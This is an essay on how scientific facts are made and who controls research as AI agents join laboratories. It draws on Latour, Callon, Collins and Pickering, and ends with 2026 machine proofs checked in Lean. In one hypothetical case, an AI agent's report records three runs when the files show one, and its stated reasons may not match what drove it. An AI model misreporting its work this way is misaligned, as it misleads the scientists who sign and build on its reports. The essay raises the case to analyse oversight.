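# Who controls the making of scientific facts when AI systems take part in research

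## How laboratory studies describe the making of a fact

Sociologists of science study how scientists come to agree on what is true. Until the 1970s, most of them counted papers and citations or traced funding, and took the results themselves for granted. Then a few began watching the daily work inside laboratories, a kind of research their colleagues came to call "laboratory studies". It showed that people, instruments and documents all play a part in making a scientific fact, and that scientists mostly forget this history once they accept the fact. AI systems now propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret results, so who controls that process has become a practical question. The sociologists developed their vocabulary by studying research on rat brains and home-made lasers, but it helps with this question because it divides the process into parts small enough to ask about separately.

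### A hormone at the Salk Institute

In October 1975 Bruno Latour, a young French philosopher who later said he had known no science and spoken very poor English, began two years in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. Guillemin's group studied the substances through which the brain controls the pituitary gland. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), which Latour wrote with the English sociologist Steve Woolgar, describes the laboratory as an anthropologist might describe an unfamiliar tribe. Its observer was struck by how much everybody wrote. Technicians pencilled numbers on tubes and on the fur of rats, and filled ledgers with what they had just done. The group sent off a paper about every ten days, and the observer estimated that each one cost $60,000 in 1975.

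Much of the equipment existed to produce material for this writing. In one test, technicians injected rats, drew off samples, tended the tubes for a week and put them through a counter, which printed a sheet of figures. They then threw the tubes away. A computer turned the figures into a data sheet, a technician drew a curve from it, and the curve went into a paper. Latour and Woolgar call such a set-up an inscription device, meaning any apparatus, or arrangement of apparatus, that turns a material substance into a figure or diagram that scientists can use directly in an argument. The term covers the whole test for one hormone, which occupied five people for three weeks in several rooms, but not a centrifuge, which only turns matter into other matter. Once the curve exists, the scientists argue about it and no longer discuss the weeks of handling behind it.

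Statements also differed in how firmly they presented a claim. Some were open conjectures. Others made a claim but commented on the strength of the evidence, or attached only a name and a date. Textbooks stated flatly that A does B, and some things were so obvious to insiders that nobody stated them until a newcomer asked. Latour and Woolgar use the word "modality" for wording that comments on a statement. For example, "The structure was reported to be X" contains a modality, and removing it leaves "The structure is X". On their account, the laboratory's daily aim was to get other scientists to drop the modalities from its claims. They admit that grammar is only a rough guide, since a reference can weaken a claim by suggesting that somebody merely said it, or strengthen it by suggesting that somebody showed it.

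Their main example is thyrotropin releasing factor (TRF), a substance from the base of the brain that makes the pituitary release a thyroid-stimulating hormone. By 1962 specialists agreed that the brain controlled this release, but nobody knew what the substance was. Guillemin decided to find its chemical structure whatever resources that took, which forced several competitors out of the field. At that stage "TRF" was a difference between two curves that kept reappearing when the group repeated the test.

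In 1966 Guillemin's group reported that enzymes which break up peptides (short chains of amino acids) had failed to destroy TRF's activity, and suggested that TRF "might not be a simple polypeptide". A rival group under Andrew Schally had just found three amino acids in equal proportions in its own samples, but these made up only 30% of the weight. Schally believed Guillemin's suggestion over his own finding and repeated it in firmer words. He then tested synthetic compounds of the three amino acids, saw no activity, and concluded that the unidentified 70% must be essential. The suggestion that TRF was not a simple polypeptide was wrong, but it had begun to lose its modality, the qualifier "might".

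In January 1969 Guillemin's chemist, Roger Burgus, reported a purer sample in which the same three amino acids made up 80% of the weight. He too tested the synthetic combinations and found no activity. This time the group took the negative result as a sign that one end of the chain needed chemical modification. After the modification, exactly one of the six possible sequences worked. Even then, in July, the group saw slight differences between the natural and synthetic material and stated in print that TRF was *not* Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2, the formula everyone accepted a few months later.

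A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules at the level of their atomic structure, ended the argument. Burgus spent months finding a way to make the sample volatile enough to go into the machine. Around September 1969 he obtained a spectrum that nobody in the field could read as significantly different from the synthetic compound's. Researchers stopped saying that TRF was "like" Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 and said that it *was* Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2. Soon people with no interest in the dispute were ordering TRF, a white powder, from chemical companies and using it as a tool. As more papers used TRF, fewer of them cited the people who had identified it.

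### Black boxes, and when to look inside them

Chemists could always explain away a match between two samples on a chromatograph, the usual device for separating mixtures. The mass spectrometer settled what the earlier tests could not, because it left very few alternative explanations and nobody in the field wanted to reargue the physics built into it. Latour and Woolgar call the spectrometer a black box, a term for any result, instrument or program that people use without reopening the question of how it works.

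Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, took the term "black box" from cybernetics, where engineers draw a box around a complicated part and attend only to its input and output. He gives the example of a computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 1985 who displays the DNA double helix on a minicomputer and takes both the helix and the computer for granted. In Cambridge in 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick could not tell whether the molecule had two strands or three, and in Massachusetts in 1980, engineers were struggling to debug the prototype of that computer.

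Latour therefore advises studying "science in the making", before the dispute closes, because "ready made science" shows none of the choices. Textbooks can hide these choices too. Watson had copied the forms of the DNA bases out of textbooks that agreed with one another. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer, objected that chemists had favoured those forms on flimsy grounds. Watson decided to believe him, cut new cardboard models, and found how the bases pair. The correction depended on Watson happening to share an office with someone who knew enough to distrust the textbooks.

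### Tacit knowledge and the experimenter's regress

Donohue's usefulness suggests that papers leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and that nobody has fully written down. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have such knowledge. The best-known case comes from Collins's earlier study, *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days.

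No one who worked only from the published articles managed to build a working laser. Collins explained why in a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021). The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor joined by a lead to the top electrode. A reader of the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but this made the lead too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to fire. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen that a metal frame held the capacitor up near the electrode. Collins holds that all knowledge has an unwritten side, even school algebra, where a pupil must know much about using "x" that no rule in the book states.

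Collins set out in 1972 to compare laser builders with physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, but he realised that the comparison failed. Laser builders know when a laser works, because its beam can make the laboratory wall smoke. The physicists had no such test for their detectors. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to have detected the waves, but others built detectors and saw nothing, and the physicists disagreed about whether a good detector would register waves.

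Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. To know whether a result is right, scientists must know that the experiment was done competently. But competence is partly tacit, and the surest sign of it is the right result. On this account, repeating the experiment cannot settle the matter by itself. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin argued that scientists can avoid the regress, for example through calibration, in which they feed the detector a known signal and see whether it responds. Collins replied that physicists could still have disputed whether an electrical pulse mimics a gravitational wave. He also denied having said that replication is impossible or that Weber's critics were irrational. Franklin's point seems right for most laboratory work, where people agree on what a known sample is, but the regress remains a problem at the frontier of research, where nobody has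 one yet.

A dispute over whether a detector works can also end. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) recounts that about half a dozen later claims to have detected gravitational waves were rejected, as Weber's had been, before mainstream physicists accepted the detection of 14 September 2015. They can now judge a detector by whether it finds the waves.

### What "constructed" does and does not imply

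Latour and Woolgar anticipated the objection that calling facts "constructed" implies scientists make them up. To call TRF constructed, they wrote, "is not to deny its solidity as a fact". Their point concerns the order of events. During the dispute, nobody could appeal to the real TRF, because people were still disputing what it was. Only after the dispute was settled could they say that reality had decided it.

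Read that way, "constructed" is a rule of method that forbids explaining scientists' agreement by the truth they agreed on. But Latour and Woolgar also wrote that the substance "is identical with perceived differences between curves", which is hard to read as method alone. A realist will answer that the molecule was in sheep's brains long before anyone drew a curve, and nothing in the TRF story contradicts this. *Latour's Prosaic Science*, a critical article, places Latour among the anti-realists who think that people make the facts. In *Do You Believe in Reality*, Latour protested that science studies had added reality to science and taken none away. Collins, who has changed position the most, at first thought the gravitational-wave work proved that the physical world was a social construct. By 1981 Collins had concluded that no study could prove this, and kept only the rule of method. That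 rule is enough for asking about control, because one can believe that TRF had its structure all along and still want to know who chose to look for it and who judged that the spectra matched.

The first edition of *Laboratory Life* had the subtitle "The Social Construction of Scientific Facts", but Latour and Woolgar dropped "social" for the second edition in 1986. They reasoned that the word no longer distinguishes anything if it covers both the trace of a pen on graph paper and a conversation between colleagues. By then Latour was moving towards actor-network theory, which describes people and things in the same vocabulary.

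### Five steps and three senses of control

Self-driving laboratories and AI agents have since joined the people and instruments. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment based on earlier results, and machines carry it out. A robot mixes a sample, an instrument measures it, a program updates its estimate of which recipe is most promising, and the cycle repeats. A well-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, though other chemists disputed claims that it had made new materials. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the literature, writing analysis code or operating an instrument. An agent may run a self-driving laboratory, but much simpler statistics can also do so, and an agent may do research that involves no physical samples.

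To say who controls research that involves such systems, it helps to divide the work into five steps. This is a working division and not the sociologists' own, and real projects loop back through it. The TRF case fills it in as follows:

1. Choosing the question: Guillemin resolved to find the structure, and American funding agencies paid for the search and at one point threatened to stop.
2. Designing the test: the groups chose which assays, enzymes and synthetic compounds to try.
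3. Carrying it out: technicians and chemists processed tons of brain tissue and ran the instruments.
4. Reading the result: Burgus and Guillemin judged whether small differences between two traces meant anything.
5. Accepting it as a fact: other laboratories stopped qualifying the statement and built on it, which no author can do on their behalf.

People often don't distinguish three senses of control: deciding (making a choice), overruling (being able to reverse a choice, whoever made it) and noticing (being in a position to see that a choice is wrong). In 1966 Schally decided what the group would test and could have reversed any of those decisions. Schally also had the three correct amino acids on paper, but had no reason to think the conclusion was mistaken.

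An automatic sampler shows the same split on a smaller scale. It is a tray of vials with a needle that feeds each sample in turn into an analytical instrument, often overnight. Suppose a student decides what to run, loads forty vials, programs the order and goes home. The supervisor, who has never touched the machine, can overrule the student by ordering the run discarded. At two in the morning the needle partly clogs and begins to draw too little from the vials. Only a technician working late notices, recognizing the sound of the pump straining, but the technician has no password and doesn't know whose samples they are, so can do nothing. In the morning the student and supervisor find forty plausible numbers, some of them too low.

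The student could have guarded against this by placing vials of known concentration at intervals through the tray, since a low reading on one of them would have revealed the fault. A choice made at the design step determines who can notice an error two steps later. When nobody has measured the substance before, there may be no known vial to add, and the experimenter's regress returns. If the fixed program is replaced with software that reads each result and picks the next vial, the student no longer decides the order, though the supervisor can still discard the run. Whether anyone can notice a bad choice then depends on what the software records and whether someone has the time and knowledge to read it.

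## The argument that instruments, animals and machines act in research

A clogged needle in an automatic sampler can change forty results overnight without anyone intending it. Most people would call this a malfunction and say that only the people in the laboratory act. In the 1980s some sociologists stopped assuming this distinction at the outset. Bruno Latour, his Paris colleague Michel Callon and the British sociologist John Law developed actor-network theory, which traces how people and things together bring about an outcome. They call anything, human or not, an actor if it affects what others in the network do. One of the studies their critics attacked hardest was about shellfish.

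### Scallops in St Brieuc Bay

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) followed three French marine researchers through the 1970s, using their papers, the records of their meetings and about twenty interviews. Dredging, starfish and hard winters had almost wiped out the scallops at Brest, and the catch in St Brieuc Bay was falling too. At a conference in 1972, the three described what they had seen in Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, where larvae attached themselves and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then moved the young scallops to the sea bed and left them for two or three years before harvesting them. Nobody knew whether this would work in Brittany, where the scallop, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species and the fishermen had only ever seen adults.

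Callon calls what the researchers did next "translation". They defined who the other parties were and what they wanted, and tried to become their spokespeople. He divides translation into four overlapping stages.

In "problematisation", the researchers defined a problem and everyone's part in it. In their account, the fishermen were ruining themselves for quick profits but would surely see the point of restocking the bay. Other scientists knew nothing about young scallops and would want to learn. The scallops needed shelter to survive. All of them supposedly depended on the answer to one question, whether the larvae of *Pecten maximus* anchor themselves to anything. Callon calls that question an "obligatory passage point", because it made the three researchers indispensable.

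"Interessement" plays on the Latin for being in between. On this account, to interest a party is to place something between it and its other ties. The researchers did this literally with the larvae. They hung lines of fine-netted bags, each with a support inside, which let in water and larvae but kept the larvae safe from starfish, currents and dredges. They used meetings, articles and graphs of the shrinking stock to interest the fishermen's delegates and scientific colleagues.

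"Enrolment" is the stage at which the parties accept their roles. The delegates agreed without discussion. The colleagues accepted a modest number of larvae as sufficient, provided the researchers acknowledged earlier work on scallops. The larvae took longest to enrol. They attached best in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tide is weakest, and within five metres of the bottom. They let go when anything disturbed the lines. Straw, broom and vegetable horsehair made poor supports because too little water passed through them. Callon describes this trial and error as negotiation with the scallops.

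In "mobilisation", a few came to stand for many. The researchers took the collectors to Brest, removed the larvae in front of colleagues, counted them, and turned the counts into tables and curves. In November 1974 a meeting at Brest accepted, on the evidence of about a hundred larvae, that *Pecten maximus* anchors. In the terms of *Laboratory Life*, the statement had lost its modality. Callon compares the count to an election, after which a delegate speaks for voters and non-voters alike. He writes that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak."

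In the following years the arrangement failed. The researchers put out their nets, but the collectors stayed empty, and they blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. One Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen took the first year's scallops from a protected area on the bottom of the bay, ignoring the plan their delegates had accepted. Colleagues, the laboratory's director and the funders began to have doubts. Callon's account ends with the three researchers redesigning their collectors and campaigning to educate the fishermen. He mentions in a note that the alliances eventually paid off, at least for the fishermen, who by 1984 were earning about £25,000 a year for five hours' work a week during half the year.

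### The argument and its premises

Callon uses the same verbs for scallops and fishermen on purpose. The Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor had already asked that sociologists explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Callon extended this to "generalised symmetry", the rule that the analyst describes humans and non-humans in one vocabulary and does not decide beforehand which of them acts. He never sets out his case as a numbered argument, but it comes to something like this:

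1. The analyst should not decide beforehand who acts.
2. To act is to make a difference to what others do.
3. The scallops' behaviour changed the research.

So non-humans can set the course of research.

The rule against deciding beforehand is easiest to accept as advice about method. If Callon had assumed, as the researchers did, that fishermen pursue their long-term economic interests, he could not have made sense of Christmas Eve. Francis Lee, a sociologist who has spent more than a decade observing the biosciences, defends the rule in this form in his 2025 article *Reassembling Agency*. The analyst stays open about which actors shape the group's direction, and may well conclude that they do so in very different ways.

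Leydesdorff (2009) argues in *Scientific Communication and Cognitive Codification* that the problem starts earlier, when unlike things are given the same description. In his view, the differences between them can then no longer explain anything, and the analyst can only tell a story. This criticism seems fair for parts of Callon's text, which uses "negotiation" both for moving a net to a calmer spot and for settling with colleagues how many larvae are enough, without explaining how the two differ.

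Callon also follows his own rule less strictly than he suggests. He begins from the three researchers, says that it matters little why they act, and grants that his story includes only actors they brought in. If he had started from the fishermen, he might have included different actors. According to Lee, later writers in the tradition tried to correct the early studies' focus on strong actors.

The argument depends mostly on how Callon defines acting. He warns readers against anthropomorphism, and it does not matter to him whether scallops do what they do because of genes or a divine plan. People take the scallops' conduct into account, and "they therefore act". Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on bots and algorithms in markets and online communities, similarly call a machine's behaviour social if it influences other actors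 and they influence it in turn. But Callon's definition leaves out intention, so his conclusion cannot assume it. "Set the course" is ambiguous here, because a rock in a river sets a boat's course by being in the way, while the pilot sets it by choosing where to go. The scallops limited which of the researchers' choices would work, but they did not exercise control in any of its three senses (deciding, overruling and noticing).

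The remaining claim is that the scallops' behaviour changed the research. The researchers certainly changed what they did, but there was a well-known dispute over whether anyone may say that the scallops caused the change.

### Epistemological chicken

Harry Collins, who had studied the laser builders and the gravitational-wave physicists, attacked this argument with another British sociologist, Steven Yearley, in *Epistemological chicken* (1992). The title refers to the game in which children dare each other to run across a road in front of traffic. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science had been playing a version of it, with each school daring to doubt more than the one before, most recently by doubting the difference between people and things.

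Collins and Yearley objected that Callon's scallop study needs the scallops to have done something, such as failing to attach, and that the only way to find out what scallops do is to do research on them. Callon is not a marine biologist, so he can either repeat what the biologists reported or speak about scallops with no authority. If he repeats the biologists, he gives back to scientists the authority that sociologists of the 1970s had learned to set aside. His theory looked radical, but it would then return to the old view that nature settles disputes and scientists tell everyone else what nature did. Collins and Yearley preferred a division of labour in which scientists at the bench take the natural world for granted, while sociologists take the social world for granted and use it to explain what scientists come to believe.

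Latour and Callon (1992) replied in the same volume with *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (Collins was then at the University of Bath.) They said their critics imagined a single line with Nature at one end and Society at the other, so that anyone who stepped back from Society must be heading for Nature. They wanted to ask instead how anything, whether a species or a social group, becomes settled enough for people to appeal to it. In 1972 it was not yet settled that the scallops anchor or that the fishermen wanted to restock the bay. The researchers got both statements accepted, but neither stayed accepted. On this view Callon does not need to know what scallops really do, because his subject is how other people tried to establish it.

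Latour and Callon also turned the charge around, arguing that Collins and Yearley doubted everything scientists said about nature but nothing sociologists said about society. Callon had made the same complaint about sociologists in 1986: "For them Nature is uncertain but Society is not." Some later readers agree. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, a paper on the philosophy of this sociology, suggests that "sociological foundationalist" fits Collins better than his own label, "empirical relativist". Collins and Yearley replied again in *Journey into space* (1992), but neither pair persuaded the other.

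The reply clears Callon of naivety but weakens his argument. If he reports only what the researchers took the scallops to be doing, his evidence shows that beliefs about scallops changed the research. Collins and Yearley would readily agree, since beliefs belong to people. If he means the scallops themselves, Collins and Yearley's question about his authority remains unanswered. Callon's wording alternates between the two. In one note the scallops are "deemed" to attach themselves, but elsewhere he writes without that qualification that the larvae detach themselves from the project.

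The empty collectors suggest a position between the two. Anyone could see that the nets were empty, and nobody's interests explain that result, because the researchers wanted the opposite. Interpreting it took expertise. Perhaps the larvae of this species do not reliably anchor, or perhaps they do and something had gone wrong with the experiment. This is the experimenter's regress again, and the researchers chose the reading that let their project continue. The scallops, or the sea, or both, produced the unexpected result, and people decided what it meant. That supports a weaker conclusion than Callon's. Non-humans can upset a course of research, but his story does not show them setting a new one.

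### Resistance without goals

The sociologist Andrew Pickering, who trained as a particle physicist and edited the volume in which the two pairs argued, took a position between them. His book *The Mangle of Practice* (1995) describes research as a process that "mangles" machines, theories and people together, changing all of them. Scientists try something, meet resistance from the material, and adjust the apparatus, the theory or their own aims before trying again.

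His first example is Donald Glaser's development of the bubble chamber, a device for recording particle tracks. Pickering (2013), in *Being in an environment*, retells it as a "dance of agency". Glaser built a set-up, stood back to film what it did, and rebuilt it based on the film, repeating this until a working chamber emerged. He could not know beforehand how a set-up would perform or, Pickering adds, how he himself would react to it.

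Collins and Yearley's objection is weaker against this version. Pickering needs to say only that Glaser did not get what he expected, and a historian can establish that from Glaser's films and from what Glaser did next. Pickering does not need to say what liquids under pressure are really like.

But Pickering did not accept full symmetry between people and things. Spinuzzi (2004), in a blog post on the book, quotes the passage in which Pickering credits actor-network theory with two insights, that human and material agency have important parallels and that each helps to make the other what it is. Pickering then argues that people, unlike quarks and machine tools, have plans and goals and work towards states of affairs that do not exist yet. He also argues that people delegate tasks to things, but things never delegate tasks to people. Spinuzzi disagrees with that last point, which seems harder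 to defend now than it did in 1995.

By 2013 Pickering had shifted his emphasis, writing that dances of agency "do not centre on or privilege the human" and that rocks and cats, as well as people, are agents. This is compatible with his earlier statement as long as "agency" means only doing things that have consequences. The earlier statement is more useful for the question of control, because the bubble chamber shaped what Glaser could build, while the wish for a better particle detector was his alone.

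### Mutual shaping and thin responsibility

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, reached a related view by watching people use a photocopier. In the early 1980s she filmed pairs of beginners trying to make copies with the guidance of a computerised help system. The system registered only actions that changed the machine's state, such as pressing a button or closing a cover, and had no access to the users' talk, puzzled looks or reasons. So a pair could do the wrong thing, happen to leave the machine in the state the program was set to check for, and receive the next instruction as though they had made no mistake.

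Suchman concluded that people and machines shape each other. The users changed what they did to suit the copier, and the designers had built their idea of the user into it. But people and machines shape each other in different ways, and describing both in the same terms can hide the difference. She also insisted that one can recognise what machines contribute without denying what people do. In her view, people and their arrangements produce the line between person and machine in each particular place, so an observer has to find out how they drew it.

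Writers in the actor-network tradition use the term "hybrid collective" for a working group of people, instruments and programs that they treat as the unit that acts. The term is accurate, since scientists cannot measure a hormone without instruments. But attributing agency to the whole group may spread responsibility so widely that nobody can be held to account.

A laboratory that adopts a program to clean noise out of its measurements will, Lee writes, "also import choices made elsewhere". Suppose that the program's threshold is too strict and it deletes a real signal. The hybrid collective made the mistake, but knowing this does not help a reader who wants the paper corrected. A programmer in another city chose the threshold, a doctoral student installed the program without testing it, and a professor signed the paper. Tracing the network is a good way to find all three, including the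 programmer, whom a conventional inquiry might miss. But it does not show which of them should have known better, because "making a difference" does not include any idea of what somebody ought to have done.

Actor-network theorists could fairly answer that they never offered a theory of blame, but others may still use their vocabulary to assign it. Tsvetkova and colleagues report research showing that people judge machines more harshly than humans for errors that cause harm. If so, the people around a program could easily shift their share of the blame onto it.

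### Four cases

How far this argument applies varies from machine to machine. Latour's example, in an essay that Collins and Yearley also attacked, was an automatic door-closer. Visitors leave a door open and the heat escapes. The owners can train every visitor, pay a porter, or fit a hydraulic arm. The arm takes energy from each person who pushes through and uses it to shut the door gently, so opening the door requires a certain strength, which small children and some old people lack. Latour suggests measuring what the arm does by imagining what people would have to do without it.

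The door-closer passes the test for acting, and laboratories are full of similar devices, such as the thermostat on an incubator. But hardly anything about them is in dispute. Somebody chose the setting, anybody can watch the door shut, and an engineer's description is enough. Collins and Yearley saw little in the essay on the door-closer beyond that description, and they seem right about this case.

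A scallop is a harder case because nobody designed it. Its behaviour can surprise everyone, and there is no manual to check that behaviour against. It depends entirely on spokesmen, who may be wrong about it, and it can contradict them only by failing to appear.

An algorithm that picks the next measurement makes something that looks much more like a choice. Suppose that a chemist wants the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield. From the runs so far, a typical program estimates the yield at each untried temperature and how uncertain that estimate is. It then scores every temperature as

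score = estimate + *k* × uncertainty

and runs the one with the highest score. The number *k* says how much the program should favour the unknown. Say that the estimate is 60% at 500 °C, give or take 2 points, and 55% at 700 °C, give or take 10. With *k* = 1 the scores are 62 and 65, and the furnace goes to 700 °C. With *k* = 0.5 they are 61 and 60, and it goes to 500 °C. The switch comes at *k* = 0.625.

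In a plain sense the program decides which run comes next, and the chemist may never have considered 700 °C. But the chemist set the goal and the range of temperatures, and somebody set *k*, quite possibly a stranger who made it the software's default. Lee's point about imported choices applies here. Pickering's line also holds, since it is the chemist who wants a high yield.

Collins and Yearley's objection hardly applies to the program's choice. Anyone with the same data and settings can run the program again and get the same answer, so nobody has to take an expert's word for what it did. (Some programs add a random element, but they can record that as well.) Chemists still have to judge what came out of the furnace.

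Suppose the chemist asks an AI agent built on a language model to find out why a catalyst stops working. The agent searches the literature, proposes that damp is the cause, writes a protocol for comparing dry and damp samples, and sends it to a technician. It then analyses the data and writes the report, including a paragraph on why it chose this experiment.

Pickering said that things never delegate tasks to people, but here a program has given the technician a task. He could answer that the chemist delegated the work through the agent, much as a manager's instructions may reach staff through a scheduling system. That answer is good when the chemist has read the protocol, but weaker when the chemist asked only about the catalyst, and the idea of testing for damp and the resulting plan first appeared in the agent's output. The plan refers to a state of affairs that does not exist yet, which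 was Pickering's mark of a goal. His criterion was not designed to settle whether the agent *has* the goal or only produces text that describes one.

Collins and Yearley's objection is also weaker in one respect when applied to the agent. It relied on scallops being unable to speak, which left biologists as the only source on what scallops do. The agent supplies its own account, which a sociologist can read without any training in catalysis, along with the searches, commands and files the agent left behind. Callon himself thought it harder to speak for entities without an articulate language, and the agent at least produces language.

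But the agent's account still has to be checked. The report may record three runs of each sample by the technician when the files show only one. The paragraph on reasons is also output from the same model, and it need not describe what led the model to suggest damp. Finding that out takes specialists in language models with their own instruments, so the dependence on experts that Collins and Yearley complained of returns, now with experts from a different field. Collins argues separately about whether a machine with no social life could mean what is written in its report. In needing this kind of check, the agent is much more like a human informant than a scallop, since sociologists do not take a scientist's recollections on trust either, which is why Latour went and watched scientists at work.

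In Callon's story, the agent also takes the place of the three researchers, because it defines the problem, arranges the test and speaks for the material. The catalyst is the counterpart of the scallops and still cannot speak. The three researchers had to open their collectors and count the larvae in front of colleagues before anyone at Brest would let them speak for *Pecten maximus*. An agent's report can reach its readers without any such check, unless somebody compares it with the records before the chemist signs it.

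## Whether a machine can discover without a scientific community

Steve Woolgar, who wrote *Laboratory Life* with Latour, asked in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985) whether sociologists should study intelligent machines as they had begun to study scientists. He examined what people were saying about artificial intelligence and about "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases. They disagreed widely about how far the technology had come, used the words "intelligence" and "expertise" loosely, and presumed a sharp difference between human and machine behaviour. Woolgar suggested that sociologists could use AI to re-examine their subject's central axiom, that there is something distinctively social about what people do.

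Four years later the philosopher Peter Slezak cited AI in an attack on the sociologists. He argued that if a machine with no social life can make scientific discoveries, then we don't need social causes to explain discovery. His evidence included BACON, a family of programs that Herbert Simon and his colleagues had written.

### How BACON reached Kepler's third law

Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and Nobel laureate in economics, wanted to show that scientific discovery is a form of problem solving. Simon's group picked famous laws from the history of science and tried to get a program to find each one from data. The philosopher Paul Thagard, reviewing their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, wrote that the group saw nothing mysterious about creativity.

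BACON searches a table of numbers for a combination of columns that has the same value in every row. Alai's *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* lists the simple rules that BACON's first version follows. If a quantity has the same value in every row, the program treats it as a constant. If two quantities increase together, it tries their ratio. If one increases while the other decreases, it tries their product.

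Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit the sun (P). The table shows the search using modern figures, with D as a multiple of the earth's distance and P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
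| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

D and P increase together, so the program divides one by the other. D/P decreases as D increases, so the program multiplies those two and gets D²/P. That increases as D/P decreases, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P². This value is almost the same for every planet, and the program reports the law D³/P² = c.

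Someone has to set how much variation the program ignores. If it accepts values within 1% of the average, it stops at Kepler's law, but at 0.1%, Mercury and Jupiter fall outside the limit and it rejects the law.

Later versions of BACON could introduce quantities that were not in the data, as well as combine columns. Simon's group gave BACON.4 the names of some batteries and wires and the current that flowed for each pairing. The program inferred that the current depended on a hidden property of each wire, which physicists call conductance.

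### Slezak's argument and the replies

Slezak published his argument in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1989, under the title *Scientific Discovery by Computer as Empirical Refutation of the Strong Programme*. The "strong programme" is David Bloor's name for his approach of explaining true and false beliefs alike. In outline, Slezak argued that:

1. According to the strong programme, the content of scientific knowledge has social causes, such as professional interests and negotiation among colleagues.
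2. BACON has no interests and no colleagues.
3. BACON derives genuine scientific laws from data.
4. So social causes are not needed to explain how anyone arrives at a scientific law.

Some of the replies that the journal printed in the same volume concerned the word "discovery". The sociologist Augustine Brannigan had already argued in a 1981 book that a discovery is something a community recognises as one. Gregor Mendel's work on peas became a significant discovery only once biology had developed a context for it. Downes made the same point against Simon in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, and added the case of Hans Krebs, who worked out how the body makes urea. For much of the time Krebs's assistant, Kurt Henseleit, did all the experiments and kept the notebooks, but the program that Simon's group wrote to simulate the discovery modelled a single scientist.

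I think this reply is a weaker objection to Slezak than its proponents supposed, because it explains why people call the third law a discovery but not why the law uses the ratio D³/P².

Collins disputed the claim that BACON works alone, first in his reply *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge* (1989) and then more fully in his book *Artificial Experts* (1990). He argued that computers seem to manage by themselves because people prepare the input and interpret the output without noticing that they do so. Someone who is 69 inches tall and multiplies by 2.54 on a pocket calculator gets 175.26 centimetres, but says "about 175" because nobody's height is definite to a tenth of a millimetre. People likewise chose and cleaned BACON's data and decided what its output meant.

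For example, whoever prepares the planetary table has already decided to pair periods with distances, rather than with brightness or number of moons. An astronomer also cannot read a planet's distance from the sun off an instrument. Kepler's distances came from calculations that assumed the planets go round the sun, so the table already depends on the Copernican system. According to Downes, Simon himself acknowledged that the BACON programs did not deal with where the data came from.

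STAHL, another program from Simon's group, is better evidence for Collins's view than BACON is. It works out what substances consist of from descriptions of chemical reactions. Alai recounts that when its users described burning as eighteenth-century chemists did, with charcoal giving off a substance called phlogiston, STAHL gave charcoal's components as phlogiston and ash. When they described the reactions in terms of oxygen, it gave the compositions that chemists accept today. The rules were the same both times, so the difference came from the people who wrote the descriptions.

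Slezak replied in the same volume. His main complaint was that his critics had changed the subject. The strong programme promised to explain the content of science, and people who type in planetary distances do not supply the cube and the square in Kepler's law. He had a point. In 1990 Simon and Yulin Qin gave the planetary figures to fourteen students without saying what the numbers were, and four of them found the law. Once the table exists, a person or program can find the law without an astronomical community, but the students' success also shows that little of the work remained by then.

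Slezak's conclusion also has a logical gap, because a program that reaches a law without social causes does not show that Kepler reached it that way. Bloor had allowed for non-social causes of belief, so BACON refutes only the view that social causes alone explain belief.

BACON could do little to settle the dispute, because it only rediscovered laws that people already knew. Alai, following the philosopher Donald Gillies, concludes that it was not properly a discovery machine. A fair test needs a machine that finds something new, and a way to check the finding without asking people who already know the answer.

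### Four results from 2026

In mathematics, language models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a proof checker can test the result. Every case below that used a proof checker used Lean. A person or program writes the theorem, the definitions and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. The result of the test doesn't depend on who found the proof or whether anyone can follow it.

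The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions by 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and that a Lean version followed the next day. The proof relies on a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI asked outside experts what to do with the proof only after the Lean version was finished, and they advised publishing the model's text as it stood. In May, according to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians had verified and shortened an OpenAI model's proof that settled an old question about distances between points in the plane. By October, outside experts were coming in after the proof had been checked, to understand it.

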